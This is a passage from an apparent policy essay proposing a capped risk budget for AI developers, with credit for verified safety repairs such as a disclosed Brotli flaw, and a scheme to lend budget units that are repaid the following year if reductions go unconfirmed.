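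Verification is easiest when a repair is public, as with the flaw in Brotli that OpenAI's tests uncovered. Even then, evaluators would have to decide whether a safer model would have found the flaw anyway, make sure that two developers didn't both claim credit for it, and cancel part of the credit as the benefit wore off. They could verify the repair but not that it prevented a catastrophe, so they would still have to estimate its benefit, though they would be starting from a repair that had happened.

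Waiting for verification also brings back the problem the exemption was meant to solve. A developer that has used 8 of its 10 units has no room for a release that adds 3, however good the evidence will look a year later. The regulator could lend it the missing unit from a small capped allowance, then deduct any reduction that evaluators failed to confirm from the following year's budget. This would work somewhat like the depreciation charge in a net golden rule, under which a government that relabels spending has to pay for it later. It would deter a developer that expected to need next year's budget much more than one that was racing to finish a decisive model this year.
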